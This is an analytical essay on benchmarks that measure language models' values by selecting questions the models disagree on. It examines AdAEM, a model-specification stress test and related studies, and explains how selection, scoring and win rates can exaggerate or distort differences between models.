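AdAEM uses four cheap models for the estimates during rewriting and a panel of nine, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4, for the final score. It later added o1 and o3-mini to find more questions, which brought the total to 12,310, covering 106 countries.

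### Scoring a question by how far it splits the models

In theory, the main part of the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Imagine that someone shows you which value an answer expressed but hides which model wrote it. The divergence measures how much the value helps you guess the model. For two models it is:

divergence = ½ × Σ a log₂(a / m) + ½ × Σ b log₂(b / m)

Here a and b are the probabilities that model A and model B express a given value, m is the average of a and b, and Σ sums over all the values. The divergence is 0 if a equals b for every value, and 1 if the models express no values in common.

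Suppose two models answer questions about a town threatened by wildfires, and each answer expresses either security or self-direction.

| Question | Model A expresses security | Model B expresses security | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the town buy more fire engines? | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Should it ban barbecues in dry weather? | 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
| Should it force people to leave their homes? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |

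The gap on the last question is four times the gap on barbecues, but the divergence is about 18 times as large. The search therefore strongly favours questions that split the models almost completely. With more than two models, the calculation compares each one with the panel average.

The second part of the score deals with values that the question itself brings up. A model asked whether schools should protect local traditions will mention tradition even if it answers no. To avoid counting that mention as a priority of the model, the theoretical score adds the divergence between the values in the question and those in each answer.

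The working version is a cruder measure that counts the shared and unshared values in the models' answers, then adds a measure of how differently the answers read. Different phrasing can therefore raise the score even when two models oppose a ban for the same reason. The printed formula also subtracts the difference between the question's values and the answer's, although under the theory it should be added. If this isn't a misprint, the search favoured answers that repeat the question's values, which it was supposed to avoid.

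### Do the selected questions measure values better?

AdAEM tested 16 models, all now old. The paper also compared its benchmark with three existing instruments: the Schwartz Value Survey, with 57 items; 40 items from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires; and ValueDCG, with 4,561 questions. Four models had collapsed or very similar profiles on these instruments but visibly different ones on AdAEM.

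The researchers consider the earlier results implausible, partly because GPT-4 and GLM-4 looked almost the same despite coming from different cultures. This reasoning assumes the models differ, which is what the test was meant to find out. The comparison also changes more than the questions. ValueDCG measures how well a model understands values, so capable models ought to score alike on it. AdAEM converts answers into win rates, which can widen small differences between scores. Measuring what the selected questions contribute would require scoring them and the generic ones in the same way.

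There is better evidence that the questions are more contentious. Two graduate students rated 50 of them and 50 general questions on a scale from 1 to 3. The selected questions averaged 2.47 for controversy, compared with 1.88 for the general ones, and the students also rated them slightly more reasonable (2.85 compared with 2.67).

In a priming test, the researchers told o3-mini that it was designed to reflect a particular value, going through all ten values in turn. They reported average changes of +31 per cent on the target value and −58 per cent on opposed values. Their detailed results imply smaller changes. The average score on the target value rose from 76.5 to 98.6 (29 per cent), and the average on opposed values fell from 76.1 to 40.6 (47 per cent). Stimulation and tradition already scored above 98 before priming, so they had almost no room to rise.

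So AdAEM detects a large, deliberate change, and opposed values move as Schwartz's theory predicts. But a model instructed to reflect security can bring up security on any topic, so generic questions might well pass the same test. The test doesn't show that AdAEM can detect the much smaller differences between ordinary models.

Each question seems to add little reliability. The researchers divided the questions into five parts, which together had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.90. If they used the standard formula, scores from any two parts correlate at only about 0.64, although each part has nearly 2,500 questions. By the same reasoning, a random 250 questions would have a reliability of about 0.15. The full set is large enough to give dependable scores, but a short version would not be.

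Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in knowledge. AdAEM targets recent and regional issues that most models haven't memorised. If one model's training data covers the effects of a campaign finance law and another's doesn't, the two models may stress different values even though they have the same priorities.

### Disagreement and gaps in the developers' rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues instead used disagreement to look for faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

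They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had three models turn each pair into a request that sets the two values against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the two values. In one of these, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

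Twelve models answered each request. Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and matched every answer to a point on that range. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six models score 1 and six score 4, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios.

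They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. They flagged an answer if at least two of three language models judged that it broke, or might have broken, the specification.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

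The middle column would rise even if the specification were perfect, because the more the answers vary, the more likely one of them is to break a rule. The last column is better evidence of a flaw in the specification. When five models respond differently and all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one such case, complying with a request risked breaking the safety rules, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

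Still, in about 95 per cent of the scenarios on which the models disagreed most, at least one OpenAI model passed, so contradictory rules explain only a small part of the disagreement. The specification often leaves the choice open. For example, when asked for help building weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm and only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges accepted every answer. The judges agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

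Selecting for disagreement also brings refusals back into a benchmark, because a refusal differs widely from a full answer. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology after a separate safety filter reacted to the subject. A scenario like this can separate two models without revealing anything about their priorities.

### Predicting behaviour from the selected scenarios

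If the differences reflect stable priorities, they should help to predict what a model does elsewhere. A researcher who signs as Tim tried this in an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. He treated each of the 43,960 scenarios as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model underlying Elo ratings:

probability that value 1 beats value 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

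Each value has a strength θ for each language model, and a further term accounts for requests that lean towards one of the two values being compared. For GPT-4.1 mini, the strength of "dramatic craft" exceeds that of "narrative restraint" by 1.73, so the model should favour dramatic craft about 85 per cent of the time. The difference for Grok 4 is 7.10, which should raise the share to more than 99.9 per cent.

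To check the rankings, Tim fitted them on 90 per cent of the scenarios and predicted the winners in the rest, 50 times over. The accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent, varied a great deal:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

There is little data for a ranking this long. With about 3,300 values and two per scenario, each value appears only about 27 times on average. The two most predictable models are also the two whose answers Zhang, Sleight and colleagues most often found to be far from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Unusual answers make a scenario more likely to count as a disagreement, so the selected set probably contains more questions on which these two models stand out than a random set would. The two models might be less predictable on a random set.

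Tim also tested the rankings in longer conversations using Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI agent questions another. He chose the four models with the best predictions and 20 pairs of values on which the rankings implied clear differences. The models usually favoured the predicted value, though GPT-4.1 mini did so less reliably. The rankings also predicted which of two models would lean further towards a value, but these predictions were correct for only some pairs of models. These predictions matter most for a benchmark meant to compare models, and they did only moderately well on examples chosen to favour them.

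In a harder test, Tim wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse, then reworded them to appeal to values the model ranked highly. Overall, the rewording had no effect on refusals. Grok 4 complied more with one set of reworded requests, but that may be chance (p = 0.02, in one of several comparisons). The rankings therefore contain some information about how models write and advise, but little about when they refuse.

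### How selection exaggerates disagreement

Models sometimes disagree by chance. Suppose two copies of the same model each favour honesty 90 per cent of the time, at random. They will give different answers to about 18 per cent of the questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If a researcher keeps only those questions, the benchmark will consist entirely of questions on which two identical models disagreed. If the copies answered those questions again, they would disagree on only about 18 per cent of them.

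The remedy is to select questions using one set of answers and score with another. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested how well one-word answers identify a language model. Its software chose the most revealing questions using half of each model's answers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Questions asked | Models identified, selected questions | Models identified, random questions |
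|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| 25 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

Selection clearly works here, although its advantage shrinks as the test gets longer. The choice of questions was less stable, since the two halves shared only four of their first ten questions. Those four were about a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile. A model's choice of dessert can help identify the model without revealing anything about honesty or loyalty, so a question that distinguishes models still needs separate evidence that it measures a value.

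Collecting new answers doesn't remove the effect of choosing unusual questions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found substantial disagreement across most models in over 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, a little under a quarter. Every scenario in the final set of 43,960 meets the cut-off, so someone who saw only that set would conclude that the models nearly always disagree.

The researchers' published profiles of the models also come from this set. Claude models stand out for ethical responsibility, Gemini for emotional depth and OpenAI's models for efficiency, and for some values one model scores 4.5 times as high as another. These figures are based on lists by Claude 4 Opus of the values that set each answer apart from the other eleven. The researchers therefore filtered out what the models have in common at two stages, first when they chose the questions and again when they analyzed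 the answers. We can infer little from a ratio of 4.5 about how different the models would seem to someone using them for ordinary work.

### Testing models that played no part in the selection

The models used to select questions determine which differences a benchmark can detect. The stress test used twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. If the Claude models and either Gemini or Grok score 1 on a scenario, and the other six models score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the scenario is kept. If Gemini alone is three points away from the other eleven, the standard deviation is only 0.83 and the scenario drops out. The selected scenarios are therefore better at separating Anthropic's models from OpenAI's than at showing what is distinctive about Gemini.

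A new model may also differ from the others on questions that the original panel answered alike, but selection has already removed those questions. Its score could then fall in the middle of the range even though its priorities are unusual. AdAEM describes profiles by topic for four models (GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral Large, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 70B), all of which belonged to the panel that scored the questions. Those results can't show how well AdAEM separates models outside the panel.

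*Benchmark^2* (2026) offers some reassurance from tests of ability. It used models trained to follow instructions to choose 35 per cent of the questions, then tested the selection on base models that had been left out. The rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.93 with those from the full tests, so about 96 or 97 of every 100 pairs of models stayed in the same order. The scores did shift, and larger models gained. But rankings of ability are probably easier to preserve than rankings of values, because a stronger model tends to do better on most questions, while a model that puts security first on one topic may not do so on the next.

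### Win rates and the size of a difference

Suppose one model always scores 6.30 for benevolence and another always scores 6.29. If a benchmark reports only win rates, the first model gets 100 per cent, just as it would against a model that always scores 2.10. Win rates measure how consistently one model scores higher than another, but not by how much.

AdAEM's final scores have this property. For each question and value, the software splits the models into those that expressed the value and those that didn't, and counts the first group as the winners. TrueSkill, a rating system for games with many players, turns these results into ratings. A model's score is its average chance of beating each of the others.

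Suppose model A expresses security in 7,100 of the 12,310 answers, and model B in 7,000 of those 7,100. Their shares are 57.7 and 56.9 per cent, so they would be hard to tell apart in use. But the software compares them only where one expresses security and the other doesn't. Model A wins all 100 of those comparisons, so their ratings could end up far apart.

This scoring also fixes the average. For any two models, the chances that each beats the other add up to 100 per cent, so the scores of all 16 models on a value must average 50. The average for benevolence would be 50 whether every model held that value strongly or none did. Win rates therefore hide how strongly the models as a group hold a value, much as ipsative scores, which have a constant total across one model's values, hide how strongly that model holds its values overall.

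A model's score can therefore change even if the model stays the same. o3-mini scored 41 on security before priming, and that score would rise if the researchers added ten models that rarely mention security. Win rates can be used to track successive versions of a model only if the comparison group stays fixed.

Answering style can also affect the scores. Before priming, o3-mini scored above 50 on nine of the ten values. It may hold nearly all of these values more strongly than the typical model, or it may fit more considerations into its three points. Publishing how often each model expressed each value, alongside the win rates, would help readers judge between these explanations and see how large the differences between models are.

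### What the results can support

AdAEM defends its focus on differences on the grounds that existing benchmarks already cover the values models share, and that people choosing a model need to know where the candidates differ. Selecting questions that models disagree on is a good method for that purpose. If two models repeatedly give different answers to a question across several wordings, the benchmark has established that they differ on it, however rare such questions are.

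A set of questions selected because models disagree on them can't establish how much the models differ in general use. A researcher can get closer by also scoring a random sample of the questions that weren't selected. Suppose the selected questions make up 10 per cent of the pool, and two models disagree on 80 per cent of them but on only 5 per cent of the rest. Their overall rate of disagreement is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5, or 12.5 per cent. That rate applies only to the pool. When every scenario in the pool sets two values against each other, as in the stress test, the rate among ordinary requests could be much lower. Estimating it requires a sample of what people really ask the models to do.
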